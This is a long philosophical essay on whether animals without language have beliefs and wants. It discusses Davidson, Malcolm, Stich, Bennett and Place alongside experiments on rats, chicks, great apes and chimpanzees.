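A deluded person may do nothing for ordinary reasons. The husband may expect the police to laugh at him, or his illness may have left him with little energy. The philosopher Gregory Currie has suggested instead that some deluded patients imagine something and mistake their imagining for a belief. One way to decide between these explanations is to look at what else the delusion leads the person to think and do. If the husband worries about where his real wife is sleeping, that is better evidence that he believes she is missing than if he never mentions her.

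Many patients do act on their delusions, sometimes violently. When Simon Wessely and colleagues interviewed recently admitted patients in the early 1990s, at least half said they had acted on their delusions. Delusions as a group therefore don't show that what people say and what they do belong to separate systems.

### Belief and opinion

Two philosophers have nevertheless divided belief into two kinds. In 1978 Daniel Dennett distinguished beliefs, which shape what we do and how we react, from opinions, which are mainly verbal. He compared having an opinion to betting on the truth of a sentence, which a dog can't do. Keith Frankish developed the idea in his 2004 book *Mind and Supermind*, which distinguishes basic beliefs from "superbeliefs". Basic beliefs show in our automatic behaviour, and Frankish held that they depend on the kinds of mental structure we share with other animals. A superbelief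 is a conscious commitment to use a claim as a premise when reasoning.

*Belief, willpower, and implicit bias*, a post on the Brains Blog, applies this to Jo, who seems to have flatly contradictory beliefs. Her unconscious, biased belief guides what she does without thinking, while her conscious, unbiased belief guides what she plans. Bleuler's generals might then have had the opinion that they were generals without the corresponding basic belief.

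Place's conditions describe opinions and superbeliefs. Only someone with language can bet on a sentence, and what a person would sincerely say is a good guide to how she has bet. The third condition is met if the bet affected what she did. But the conditions give us no reason to deny that animals have basic beliefs. By 1999 Place accepted that a creature without speech could want and expect things, which is close to what Frankish meant by a basic belief. Place and Frankish would still have disagreed about whether to call it believing.

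Schwitzgebel doubts that the mind divides so neatly, and Juliet's case shows why. If a colleague asked her about the interviews, she would say that the black applicant didn't seem very sharp. That judgement comes from her bias, but the judgement is as conscious and as easy to state as her belief in equality. She might even give it as her reason for hiring someone else.

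## Arguments about a dog that barks at the wrong tree

People say that dogs think things, even though a dog can't bet on the truth of a sentence. The American philosopher Norman Malcolm gave the best-known example in "Thoughtless Brutes", a lecture he published in 1973. A dog is chasing the neighbour's cat. The cat runs straight for an oak, swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, so it rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. Anyone watching would say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

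This remark explains why the dog is barking at the oak. The cat isn't there, so its real location can't explain the barking. We have to mention where the dog takes the cat to be, and also what the dog wants, because a dog that was afraid of cats would keep away from the tree. Jonathan Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, extended Geach's point about the gardener to animals.

Perhaps there is a simpler explanation, though: any chase that ends at a tree trunk sets off barking, and the dog has no view about the cat at all. Bennett's *Thoughts about Thoughts* described what would count against this. The animal would often bring about one kind of result by many different movements, in response to many physically different clues that it can get that result. Suppose the dog hears claws on the maple and runs across to it. Another day it picks up the cat's scent and squeezes through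 a hedge to reach the right tree. These episodes have no sight, sound or movement in common, but each is what we would expect of a dog that wanted the cat and thought it was there. We would have no reason to attribute that want and belief to a dog that only ever barked at the nearest trunk.

### Thinking so without having the thought

Malcolm was arguing against Descartes, who held that animals have no thoughts. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, Descartes seems to have meant thoughts that occur at a particular moment, and he took speech to be the only certain sign of them. Malcolm replied that thinking that something is so differs from having the thought that it is so. For example, Ruth may walk to the station thinking that her season ticket is in her coat, although the ticket doesn't cross her mind until she reaches the barrier. In Malcolm's view, the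 dog thinks that the cat is up the oak, but it would be odd to say that this thought has occurred to it.

So we can agree with Descartes that no silent statement runs through the dog's mind and still say that the dog thinks something. But this doesn't answer Place, who also accepted beliefs that never cross the believer's mind. If someone asked Ruth on the way to the station, she would say that the ticket is in her coat, but the dog would say nothing.

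Malcolm relied mostly on how people naturally talk, but people can say something naturally without meaning it literally. Quine thought we speak of animals' beliefs in a "dramatic idiom", in which we imagine ourselves in the dog's position and say on its behalf what we would say if we were barking at a cat up a tree. Place similarly objected that we invent a speaker when we report an animal's beliefs.

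Bennett (1988), in *Thoughtful Brutes*, took the opposite view. He conjectured that many animals have beliefs and wants, and that saying so is "a sober though perhaps not basic statement of fact". He admitted he didn't know what ultimately connects behaviour with belief, but he thought people have fairly disciplined ways of inferring one from the other, even if pet owners don't always use them. If he is right, the person at the window has a hypothesis about the dog and could check it by watching what the dog does next.

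### The oldest tree in sight

Donald Davidson, who had argued that reasons are causes, denied that animals have beliefs or any other propositional attitudes. In "Rational Animals" (1982), he returned to Malcolm's dog and supposed that the oak was the oldest tree in sight. He asked whether the dog thinks that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight, or that it went up the same tree as last time, and found it hard to make sense of these questions.

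1. Belief reports are opaque, because they describe how the believer thinks of something.
2. If a creature doesn't speak, nothing it does can show which description matches its way of thinking.
3. So we are never justified in giving a report of this kind about a dog.

Some critics, including John Searle, took Davidson to be assuming that a thought doesn't exist if nobody can verify what it is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Davidson denied relying on this assumption. He meant the argument only to weaken our confidence in what we say about dogs.

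The dog's behaviour could probably help us choose between the descriptions. If an even older tree stood beside the oak, the dog would presumably still bark at the oak, which is evidence that it doesn't think of the oak as the oldest tree. To find out whether it thinks of the oak as the tree the cat used last time, we could let the cat escape unseen and watch where the dog looks first. The philosophers David Armstrong, Colin Allen, Marc Bekoff and José Bermúdez have argued that research on what animals can tell apart could narrow down the descriptions in this way. Researchers could also stipulate what their words mean, so that they credit the dog with no more than it needs to behave as it does.

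Such tests may never show whether the dog thinks of the oak as a tree or as a tall thing with bark. But human beliefs are not always so definite either, as Adina Roskies suggests in *Davidson on Believers* (2015). Schwitzgebel's woman at the fridge has a belief about the beer, even if there is no fact about which sentence her mind retrieved. The logician Richard Routley also argued in a 1981 paper that the alleged problems in attributing beliefs to animals do not rule out doing so.

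Roskies found a further mistake in arguing from opacity to language. Even if beliefs and sentences share a feature that most other things lack, it doesn't follow that a believer must have a language, because something else might have the feature too. And if Fodor is right that the brain has an inner code, a dog might have one without being able to speak or understand English.

Armstrong offered another way to avoid Davidson's question. He held that when we say the dog thinks the cat is in the tree, we identify what its belief is about without saying how the dog conceives of it. Philosophers call this a *de re* report, from the Latin for "about the thing". On this reading, we can say of the oldest tree in sight that the dog thinks the cat is in it, just as we can say of the president of Yale that David believes him to be a spy. But we would still need to know that the dog's belief is about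 a tree and not, say, a tree's surface.

### What a dog would have to know about trees

Davidson's second argument is that we can't know even this.

1. A belief is about a tree only if the believer has many other beliefs about trees, most of them true.
2. Many of these must be general beliefs, for example that trees grow, need water and can burn.
3. Only speech could give us good grounds for crediting a creature with general beliefs.
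4. So we have no good grounds for saying that a dog believes anything about a tree.

Davidson supported the first step with a question about ancient people who supposedly believed that the earth was flat. If they had no idea that the earth is a large, cool body circling a hot star, can we be sure that they were thinking about the earth at all? Davidson thought it was enough that the question made us less sure, so he didn't need to answer it. But ancient farmers ploughed the earth, walked on it and buried their parents in it. They seem much more likely to have been wrong about the earth than to have had no beliefs about it.

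Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore made a more general objection. No two people share all their background beliefs about anything, so if what a belief is about depended on all of them, no two people could have beliefs about the same thing. Davidson could reply that he required only a large number of beliefs, not a fixed list. But then we need a reason to think that the dog has too few. It behaves as if cats climb trees, trees stay where they are, and dogs can't follow cats up them. In a 2000 paper, the philosopher Hans-Johann Glock concluded that Davidson's arguments only limit animals to simple thoughts, of the kind that behaviour can show without words. Such thoughts may need few background beliefs.

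Bennett was closer to Davidson on general beliefs. He described a dog that hides from a man who looks like someone who kicked it yesterday. The kick affects what the dog does, and perhaps makes it believe that this man is dangerous. But the dog doesn't have to think "someone like this kicked me yesterday", or, even if it hides from every such man, that all of them are dangerous. Bennett suspected that a creature could show it had thoughts about the past, or general thoughts, only by using a language with something like a past tense and words such as "all". He distrusted people who saw a reproachful "there you go again" in an animal's face, because what they saw depended too much on how they felt about animals.

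Bennett thought that only some kinds of language would do. He imagined a creature called the Describer, who quickly and accurately reports whatever is in front of him but can't talk about the past or make generalisations. Bennett expected readers to feel that the Describer was more like an elaborate thermometer than one of us. So on his view, speech matters because of the kinds of thought it can express, and a creature could talk without having most of them.

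Bennett's position gives a good reason to resist Davidson's conclusion while accepting that general beliefs may need language. "The cat is in that tree" concerns one cat, one tree and the present moment, so it is the sort of belief Bennett allows animals. Malcolm's wording, that the cat *went up* the oak, adds a claim about the past. The dog may remember the cat climbing, or only believe it is up there now, and we can't tell which from its barking at the tree.

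### Whether a believer needs the concept of belief

Davidson put most weight on a third argument, which Roskies sets out in these steps.

1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.
4. So a creature that has any propositional attitudes has language.

Davidson defended the step from having beliefs to having the concept of belief with the example of a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket. The man empties the pocket, finds no coin and is surprised. Davidson held that to be surprised in this way, the man must realise that his belief was false, and must therefore have the idea that a belief can be false. He thought that anyone who has beliefs must be capable of this kind of surprise.

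Roskies replied that the argument depends on what we mean by "the concept of belief". If having the concept means being able to credit other people with false beliefs, most psychologists think that children acquire it at about four. But a child of two or three who says "I think the ball is under the bed" surely has a belief about the ball. On this meaning, believing doesn't require the concept. (Some experiments suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If they do, the concept doesn't require language, and the argument still fails.)

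On a much weaker reading, having "the concept of belief" means understanding that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies found it plausible that believers need this understanding, but denied that they need language for it. Infants and monkeys look longer at a scene they didn't expect, which she counted as surprise.

She also considered a meaning between these two, on which a creature must be able to credit itself or others with mental states but need not understand false belief. She found no good argument that believers need this ability. If anything, it seems that a creature must be able to believe things before it can have beliefs about its beliefs. She concluded that Davidson's argument sounds convincing only because readers give "the concept of belief" a weak meaning when they agree that believers need it, and a strong one when they agree that the concept requires language.

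Her evidence about surprise is less decisive than she supposed. Suppose the dog sniffs around the oak, finds no trace of the cat, and trots over to the maple. It has corrected its mistake about where the cat is, but it may not have thought "I was wrong". Similarly, an infant that looks longer may have registered a mismatch without thinking about its own expectation. Davidson could reply that surprise, as he meant it, involves thinking about one's own beliefs, but then it is harder to see why every believer must be capable of it.

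Here, too, Bennett accepted part of what Davidson said. In Dickens's *Our Mutual Friend*, a wife tells her husband that she believes that he believes that she believes that they have as much money as they need. It is hard to imagine behaviour without words that would show the same thing. In 1988 Bennett knew of no persuasive evidence that any animal had thoughts about thoughts, though he examined experiments that were supposed to provide it. He was inclined to think people can express such thoughts only because they have words like "believe" and can put one belief report inside another. But he did not think a dog needs thoughts about thoughts to have beliefs about cats.

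Davidson admitted that his case for linking the concept of belief to language was incomplete. He compared the way we arrive at the idea of an objective world to the way a surveyor locates a distant point by taking bearings from two places. Two creatures react to the same object and to each other, and by talking they come to see the object as independent of them both. He said he didn't know how to show that this was the only way to get the idea. Roskies asks why the creatures have to talk when they could act together in some other way. She also objects that each would have to regard the other as part of an external world before their interactions could give it the idea of one.

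### Stich and the buried bone

Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, thought there was a strong case both for and against animals having beliefs. He began with a man who sees his wife put beer in the fridge. Hours later, while eating salty crisps, the man says he would like a beer and gets one from the fridge. Stich couldn't imagine explaining this without mentioning what the man believed and wanted. If we replace the beer with something a dog would like and leave out the remark, the story describes equally ordinary dog behaviour. People and dogs are related and behave alike in many ways, so it would be remarkable if beliefs and wants explained what people do but not what dogs do.

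Stich then tried to say what a dog believes. Fido watches his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, then paws at the spot. Fido has no idea what bones do in a body. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale. He couldn't tell a real bone from a plastic one covered in suitably flavoured soya, and nobody could explain the difference to him. If a person were this ignorant about bones and couldn't be taught, we wouldn't say that he believed there was a bone in the yard. Stich thought the same problem would arise for "meat", "yard" and "bury", and for almost any other belief we might attribute to Fido.

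Armstrong expected that animal psychologists would eventually discover what dogs believe, though it might take them generations. Stich asked us to suppose that they find a long list of shapes, textures and chemical properties, and that a dog, Fido, treats something as a bone when, and only when, it has them. We still can't say what Fido believes when he sees a bone. If we say he believes that there is a bone in front of him, we credit him with too much knowledge of bones, and if we list the properties instead, we credit him with knowledge of geometry and organic chemistry.

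Stich also thought that *de re* reports could not solve the problem as Armstrong hoped. In English, we can replace a description of the thing a belief is about with another description of the same thing, but we can't replace what the believer thinks about it with another predicate that applies to the same things. Suppose Jones believes that the head of his department is going to sit in on his class. By coincidence, the people who are going to sit in are exactly the people who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. It doesn't follow that Jones believes that the head of his department has seen a panda born. Armstrong would need to allow this second kind of replacement to avoid saying how Fido thinks about bones and burying. Stich accepted that we could invent a verb that allowed it, but that verb wouldn't mean what "believes" means now.

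Stich argued that we can say what someone believes about a subject only if that person shares many of our own beliefs about it. Davidson instead required the background beliefs to be true. On Stich's view, the main obstacle to saying what Fido believes is that he shares too few of our beliefs, not that he can't speak. We would have the same difficulty with a scientist of the distant future who lectured on a theory unlike anything we know.

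If we insist that a state isn't a belief unless we can say what its content is, we have to deny that the future scientist believes her own theory, which is absurd. Belief would also be a poor concept for science, because whether a creature had beliefs would depend on how much it resembled us. If we instead accept beliefs whose content we can't state, Stich thought, we have no way to call them true or false, or to judge whether the believer is reasoning well. On whether animals have beliefs, he borrowed his young son's answer, "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't," and concluded that our ordinary concept of belief doesn't settle the matter.

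Malcolm's dog example suggests that accepting such beliefs is less of a problem than Stich feared. We may not know whether the dog thinks of its quarry as a cat or as a small furry thing that runs away, or whether it thinks of the oak as a tree. But if the oak is empty, the dog's belief is false on all these versions. If there were a squirrel in the oak, the belief would be true on some versions and false on others, and we might learn something from whether the squirrel satisfied the dog. So we can sometimes tell that a belief is false even when we can't say exactly what it is.

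A rough report can also be useful. We can use "Fido thinks there's a bone there" to predict where he will dig, though not how he would react to a whale's collarbone. It seems better to say that Fido has beliefs we can report only roughly than to say that he has none.

### What Place left to animals

Place followed Davidson in thinking that we can swap descriptions freely in reports about animals. But Davidson would have denied that the dog said to want its master to throw a four-foot stick has any wants, strictly speaking. Place accepted that the dog has this want and denied only that the report of it is opaque.

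However, a three-foot stick would probably please the dog just as much. If "a four-foot stick" only identifies the stick at the master's feet, it is a harmless way to report what the dog wants. But if it is meant to describe what would satisfy the dog, it is misleading, because the length makes no difference. So changing the description can make a report of an animal's want false by getting its goal wrong, even though nobody has misquoted the animal. Place rejected this explanation for Jones and his pot because of the dog and its stick, but that doesn't seem to be a good enough reason.

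Suppose we say that Malcolm's dog barks at the oak because it wants the cat and thinks the cat is up there. In 1981 Place treated explanations of this kind as quotations, so he would have objected. He said that the charge of anthropomorphism could "perhaps be made to stick" in such cases. But by the end of his life he could have said that the dog wants the cat and expects to find it in the oak. This explains the barking just as well, and covers most of what Bennett meant by a belief about the present.

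Place was more generous about consciousness. In *Two concepts of consciousness*, a paper from around 1990, he asked how much of our mental life we should attribute to animals that have nothing like human language. He distinguished two senses of the word. Consciousness in the "biological/private" sense includes selective attention, forming concepts and mental images, emotional reactions and motivation. He thought we should not hesitate to attribute this to all warm-blooded vertebrates (mammals and birds). Consciousness in the "linguistic/social" sense is a connected system of beliefs that people have put, or could put, into sentences, and he thought only humans have it.

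So Place could say that the dog at the oak is attending to the branches, is excited by the chase, and perhaps has an image of the cat. He could even say that it has a concept of cats, since he thought that animals, like us, form concepts. He therefore did not have to accept the argument about Fido, that a creature so ignorant about bones has no concept of them. He denied that dogs have a system of beliefs that they could state.

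None of the three conditions explains why he stopped at warm-blooded animals. Dogs can't talk, and neither can lizards or octopuses. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey offers a possible reason in *Did Warm-Bloodedness Pave the Path to Sentience?* He proposes that a constant body temperature changed how birds and mammals lived in ways that made sentience essential, and also prepared their brains to produce it. His hypothesis is about how feeling evolved and is unrelated to who can make assertions.

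Doubts about animal consciousness aren't always based on language either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* describes the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux's argument that much of what we call a fear response comes from a "defensive survival circuit" separate from the mechanisms of conscious experience. If he is right, a dog's cowering is weaker evidence that it feels afraid than it appears. But LeDoux says the same about people, so his argument doesn't depend on animals' inability to speak.

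The dispute about belief does affect whether animals have one kind of consciousness. The philosopher Ned Block calls it "access consciousness", which means having information available for reasoning, planning and directing attention. He thinks that many animals have it and that it doesn't require speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Davidson's followers would probably disagree, because they deny that animals have thoughts to reason with. But feeling something is different from having information available to reason with, so whether it hurts the dog to tear a claw on the oak doesn't depend on whether the dog could have told anyone that the cat was up there.

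## Tests of goals and beliefs in rats and chimpanzees

Place said that when we credit an adult with a belief, we can check our guess against what she has said and what she has understood of other people's words. We can't do either for a dog that barks at the wrong tree. But an experimenter can control what an animal sees and hears, change what it wants, and test whether its behaviour changes as we would expect if it had the belief and the want.

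### Bennett's rule against easy explanations

A belief explains an act only together with a want, so we can always keep a bad guess about one by changing our guess about the other. Suppose an animal climbs a tree. Perhaps it wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire up there, or it was hungry and thought the treetop was edible. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, called this way of inventing explanations "the libertine procedure" and thought it worthless. The procedure can explain anything an animal has done, but it can't predict what the animal will do next.

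Bennett's rule restricts both the beliefs and the wants we can attribute to an animal. The beliefs must depend in a regular way on what its senses take in, so we can't attribute a belief about a fire whenever that would be convenient. The wants must stay much the same over time, or change only with something we can observe, such as a large meal. If an animal's basic wants changed quickly and without any outward sign, nobody could predict or explain its behaviour. Bennett thought that, for evolutionary reasons, there are no such animals.

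He assumed that the causes of behaviour are in the nervous system, not in beliefs and wants, but that explanations by belief and want pick out patterns a physiologist would miss. For example, an animal escaping from a predator might climb, swim or lie still, and these responses may have nothing in common except that each makes escape more likely. Place's third condition does require a cause, but only in the sense that the animal would have acted differently without the want or the belief, which an experiment can test.

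### Rats that stopped pressing

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a test in 1990 for when a belief and a desire explain an animal's act. As they restated it in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), experiments must show that the act comes from a rational interaction between the two. The belief must be about the act's effects. So if a rat presses a lever to get food, it should press less when pressing no longer produces food or when it no longer wants the food.

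Dickinson had already tested the second requirement with Christopher Adams in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes the experiment. Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Then, away from the lever, they gave some of the rats pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Other rats had both the pellets and the illness, but not together. After several rounds, the first group ate fewer pellets than the second. The experimenters then gave all the rats access to the lever again, but pressing it no longer delivered anything. The rats that had gone off the pellets pressed it less than the others did.

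No pellets arrived during this test. If they had, the rats might have stopped pressing simply because something nasty followed each press. Illness had never followed a press either, so the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are now bad. If they had kept pressing as much as the others, the most likely explanation would have been a habit, in which the sight of the lever triggers the movement whether or not the rat still wants the pellets.

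Robert Rescorla's experiments in the 1990s make it unlikely that the rats were just queasy or less inclined to do anything. He taught rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then made them ill after they ate one of the foods. When they could choose between the lever and the chain, they cut back on the action that had earned that food. The lever might still have put them off by reminding them of the food, even if they had no idea that pressing produced it. This is one reason for Heyes and Dickinson's other requirement. The philosopher Susan Hurley says in *Making sense of animals* that rats meet it too, because they press less when pressing stops being a way to get food.

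The result doesn't fit Skinner's distinction between contingency-shaped and rule-governed behaviour very well. No consequence of pressing had weakened it before the test, so the change is hard to call contingency-shaped. It wasn't rule-governed either, because the rats had no verbal statement of what would happen. Ruth could catch a train she had never caught before because what would follow if she waited for the 7.20 could be put into words. The rats also seem to have acted on what would follow, but without language.

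*Coordination of Actions and Habits in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex of Rats* (2003) reports that rats normally respond to a change in the value of a reward after limited training, but not after extended training. Damage to one part of the frontal cortex removed this sensitivity even in rats with little training. So two rats can press the same lever in the same way when only one of them is pressing because it wants the pellets. Long practice may not always have this effect, since López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite a study with contrary evidence.

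The overtrained rat is like a woman who takes her umbrella every day because it hangs on the strap of her bag. If asked why she takes it, she would sincerely say that she wants to stay dry. But if she still took it on a day when she wanted to get soaked, we would have good reason to think she was wrong about why she takes it. Changing what someone wants is a better way to check this than asking her.

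### Sugar that the rat has not tasted again

A rat may fail the test even if its pressing does depend on what it wants. Balleine and Dickinson made rats ill just once after they had earned sucrose, and found that the rats went on pressing unless they had tasted the sucrose again before the test. The rats were less inclined to go to the place where the sucrose arrived, however, whether or not they had tasted it again. Hurley contrasts pressing a lever with approaching food in much the same way:

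| What the rat does | When the act stops bringing food | When the food has been followed by illness |
|---|---|---|
| Presses a lever | Presses less | Presses less only after tasting the food again |
| Approaches the food | Keeps approaching | Approaches less at once |

Balleine and Dickinson proposed that the illness leaves a hidden link with the sucrose, and that the rat discovers its dislike of the sucrose only by tasting it again. But Rescorla's rats worked less for the food without tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues thought the difference might depend on how close an act comes to the reward. They taught 16 thirsty rats to work a lever and a chain in a fixed order, and then rewarded them with sucrose in a single session. Half became ill immediately afterwards and half six hours later. In a test without sucrose the next day, the rats whose illness had been immediate performed the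 second action less than the others did, but the first just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again made rats perform the first action less but had no effect on the second.

If a rat works towards sucrose but loses interest near the end, it is hard to say whether it still wants the sucrose. Like Juliet, the professor who argues for racial equality but grades unfairly, the rat seems to be an in-between case. We can describe what it will do at each stage without deciding whether it wants the sucrose.

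Heyes and Dickinson took such cases as a warning against deciding too quickly that an animal has failed. For example, a researcher might make hungry rats thirsty instead, expecting this to change how much they want a sugar solution. If the rats worked for the solution just as before, she might conclude that their wants did not explain their behaviour. But Dickinson and Gerard Dawson had found that the switch affects rats' behaviour only if they have previously had both the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, the switch would not have changed the want she was trying to test.

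### Chicks that chased their food away

Heyes and Dickinson also needed an example of behaviour that looks as if it depends on a belief but doesn't. They used Hershberger's experiment on 40 hungry chicks, reported in *An approach through the looking-glass* (1986). He put each chick in a straight alley with a familiar food cup, which a machine moved in the same direction as the chick. For half of the chicks, the cup moved twice as far as they did, so they could reach the food only by walking away from it. If one of these chicks ran 10 centimetres towards the cup, the cup retreated 20, but if the chick walked 10 centimetres away, the cup followed it for 20 and ended up 10 centimetres closer.

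Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup on each trial. The chicks that had to walk away from the cup to reach it succeeded on 35 per cent of trials when only the cup moved, and on 22 per cent when their visible surroundings moved with it. For the other 20 chicks, the cup moved only half as far as they did, so they could still reach it by walking towards it. They succeeded on 99 per cent of trials when only the cup moved, and on 94 per cent when the surroundings moved too. When Hershberger turned the machine off at the end, every group reached the cup on at least 96 per cent of trials.

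Hershberger's Chick No. 3 did much better than the rest of its group, failing only six of its last 60 trials. It faced the side wall with its head up and sidestepped until a piece of shiny tape above the cup was straight in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it looked down in the wrong place, it chased the cup away like the other chicks, but soon went back to sidestepping. The chick might have sidestepped as a means of getting food, or just out of a habit that food had reinforced. To find out, someone would have had to make the food unattractive and see whether the chick stopped sidestepping.

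Hershberger thought that the chicks had a goal. In his view, a chick intends to see the cup loom larger, and its legs automatically do what normally makes this happen, so they did the wrong thing when the machine reversed the effect of walking. On this view, the chicks' behaviour had what Place called directedness, since they kept trying to get to the food, but it showed no sign of being guided by a belief about which way of walking would get them there.

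### Whether the test is too narrow

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff thought Heyes and Dickinson were asking for the wrong kind of evidence. They argued that one experiment can't refute a claim about an animal's beliefs, because we can always revise some other assumption instead. They also thought the test took too little account of how animals evolved and live. No wild chick has to run away from its food, and a success rate of about 30 per cent might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works.

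Heyes and Dickinson said they had never assumed a single experiment could settle the matter. To answer the point about the success rate, they described a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food. When they arranged for pecking at the signal to cancel the food, the pigeon gradually stopped pecking. Once it had stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had been pecking because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food without pecking should not have made it start again.

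This is a good answer for the pigeon, but it doesn't show what kept the chicks running. When only the cup moved, the chicks that had to walk away got better for a while and then worse, which resembles the pigeon's cycle. But Hershberger thought they had learned to head for the shiny tape, and then began turning towards the cup too early.

The more general disagreement is about behaviour that suits an animal's normal surroundings. Sunflowers turn towards the light, which is good for them, but that doesn't mean they have beliefs about it. Heyes and Dickinson argued that evolution can make behaviour look rational when the animal isn't reasoning, so we have to test it in unusual conditions, where the inherited response no longer works. Andrews and Radenovic, in *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief*, instead recommend beginning with animals in their normal social and ecological surroundings.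 Both kinds of research seem necessary, because watching animals in the wild can show us what they need to keep track of, but we may need unusual experiments to find out how they do it.

Allen and Bekoff also pointed out that a belief might affect behaviour without the animal choosing a means to an end. This seems right, because human beliefs often do this. Someone who believes that a friend has died may cry without trying to achieve anything. Heyes and Dickinson accepted that such cases may exist in animals, but asked how we could tell them from behaviour that involves no belief. We can often ask a person what they believe, but for a bee that may have a map of its surroundings in its head, Heyes and Dickinson thought we would need to see it use the map sensibly. Their test is therefore better at showing that an act depends on a belief than at showing that an animal has no beliefs.

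In *Intentionality*, Allen (2001) objected to defining belief before doing the research. Chemists studied gold by its colour, density and hardness long before they knew about its atoms. If they had defined it by those properties, they would have ruled out in advance the possibility that gold, like carbon, occurs in more than one form. Allen thought researchers could start from several rival accounts of belief and find out which was most useful. On that approach, Heyes and Dickinson's requirements could be a good way to find some clear cases of belief even if they don't define it.

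### A man searching the wrong haystack

Other experiments test whether animals understand other creatures' beliefs. In 1988 Bennett found no persuasive evidence that they do. Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), tested chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans with a method other researchers had developed for human infants. The apes watched films while a device tracked their eyes. In one film, a man fights with someone in an ape costume, called King Kong, who then hides in one of two haystacks. Later King Kong leaves without the man seeing. The man comes back and walks between the haystacks, giving no sign of which he will search.

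Krupenye and colleagues made two versions. In one, King Kong moves from the first haystack to the second while the man is watching, so the man should search the second. In the other, King Kong moves after the man has left, so the man should search the first. An ape therefore couldn't get both right by always looking at the first hiding place or always at the last.

Of the 40 apes that saw this film, 30 looked at one of the haystacks as the man approached, and 20 of them looked first at the one where he should have thought King Kong was. Guessing would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. In a second film, King Kong hid a stolen stone in one of two boxes. Of 30 apes, nearly all of which had also seen the first film, 22 looked at a box and 17 of them looked first at the correct one. Guessing would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2 per cent of the time.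 Krupenye and colleagues then combined the results for the 29 apes that saw both films and found that the preference for the correct place was very unlikely to be due to chance.

The apes may not have been thinking about what the man believed. Krupenye and colleagues acknowledged that the apes could have used a rule that people look for things where they last saw them, but thought this rule couldn't explain all the other evidence. In one experiment, for example, apes seemed to use their own experience of an opaque-looking object to work out whether someone else could see through it. But apes had failed earlier tests that required them to choose food based on another's false belief.

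Looking at a haystack brings an ape no reward, so we can't use Heyes and Dickinson's test to find out why it looks. The films are good evidence that apes expect a man to search in a particular spot. By the end of his life, Place accepted that a creature without speech could expect things. If the apes also understood why the man would search there, they would have at least part of the concept of belief. Davidson thought that every believer needed this concept and that no creature without language could have it.

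### A rattle, a stone and a leaf

Davidson's man with the missing coin was surprised because he discovered that his belief was false. Recent experiments test something close to this by giving chimpanzees reasons to change their minds. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees a clue that food was in one place, let them choose, and then gave them a clue that it was somewhere else. Some clues were better than others; an experimenter might shake a box so that something rattled, or let the chimpanzee see the food inside (University of St Andrews, *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs*, 2025).

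The chimpanzees usually kept their first choice if the new clue was weaker and changed it if the new clue was stronger. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference abstract, reports two experiments of this kind with 15 chimpanzees. The chimpanzees were more likely to switch when the first clue was weaker, with chi-squared values of 14.03 and 20.52. A difference that large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments, but these values don't show how often the chimpanzees switched.

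A simple explanation is that seeing food might create a strong expectation and hearing a rattle a weak one, and the chimpanzee might go wherever its expectation is stronger. It wouldn't have to think about the clues.

A further experiment with 22 chimpanzees makes that explanation less convincing. A chimpanzee heard something rattle in a container and chose it. The experimenter then took out either a stone or a leaf. The stone could have made the noise, so the rattle was no longer a good reason to expect food, but the leaf could not have, so something else was probably still inside. In another version, the chimpanzee saw what looked like food through blurry glass, and the experimenter then revealed either a picture of an apple stuck to a screen or a clear screen. The chimpanzees switched more often after the stone or the picture than after the leaf or the clear screen (χ² = 16.27), and the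 effect was similar for sounds and sights.

Neither the stone nor the picture gave the chimpanzees any new evidence about the other container. The leaf shows that they weren't simply put off when something inedible came out. They seem to have connected the noise with what could have caused it.

Schleihauf and colleagues go further and say that chimpanzees reflect on their evidence. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* contrasts this with the way an amoeba follows chemical signals to food without reflecting. But an animal could do more than an amoeba does without thinking about its own beliefs. Like a dog that gives up on the oak and tries the maple, chimpanzees may correct a mistake without thinking that they were wrong.

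In another experiment, 22 chimpanzees each made a choice and then saw a competitor choose the other option. Each chimpanzee could see whether the competitor had evidence, even if it couldn't see what the evidence was. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often when only the competitor had evidence than when only they did. Of these results, this is the closest to learning from what someone else says, but it is also the weakest statistically (p = .043).

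### Reasons that work in only one place

A chimpanzee that reasons well about food might not reason as well about other things. Hurley argued that animals can have their own reasons for acting even if they can use those reasons only in certain situations. She called these "islands of practical rationality". In her hypothetical example, a monkey sees that A dominates B and B dominates C, and treats A as dominant over C without ever having seen them together. It could use this information for several purposes. But it might be unable to work out that if one tree has more fruit than a second, and the second has more than a third, then the first has more than the third.

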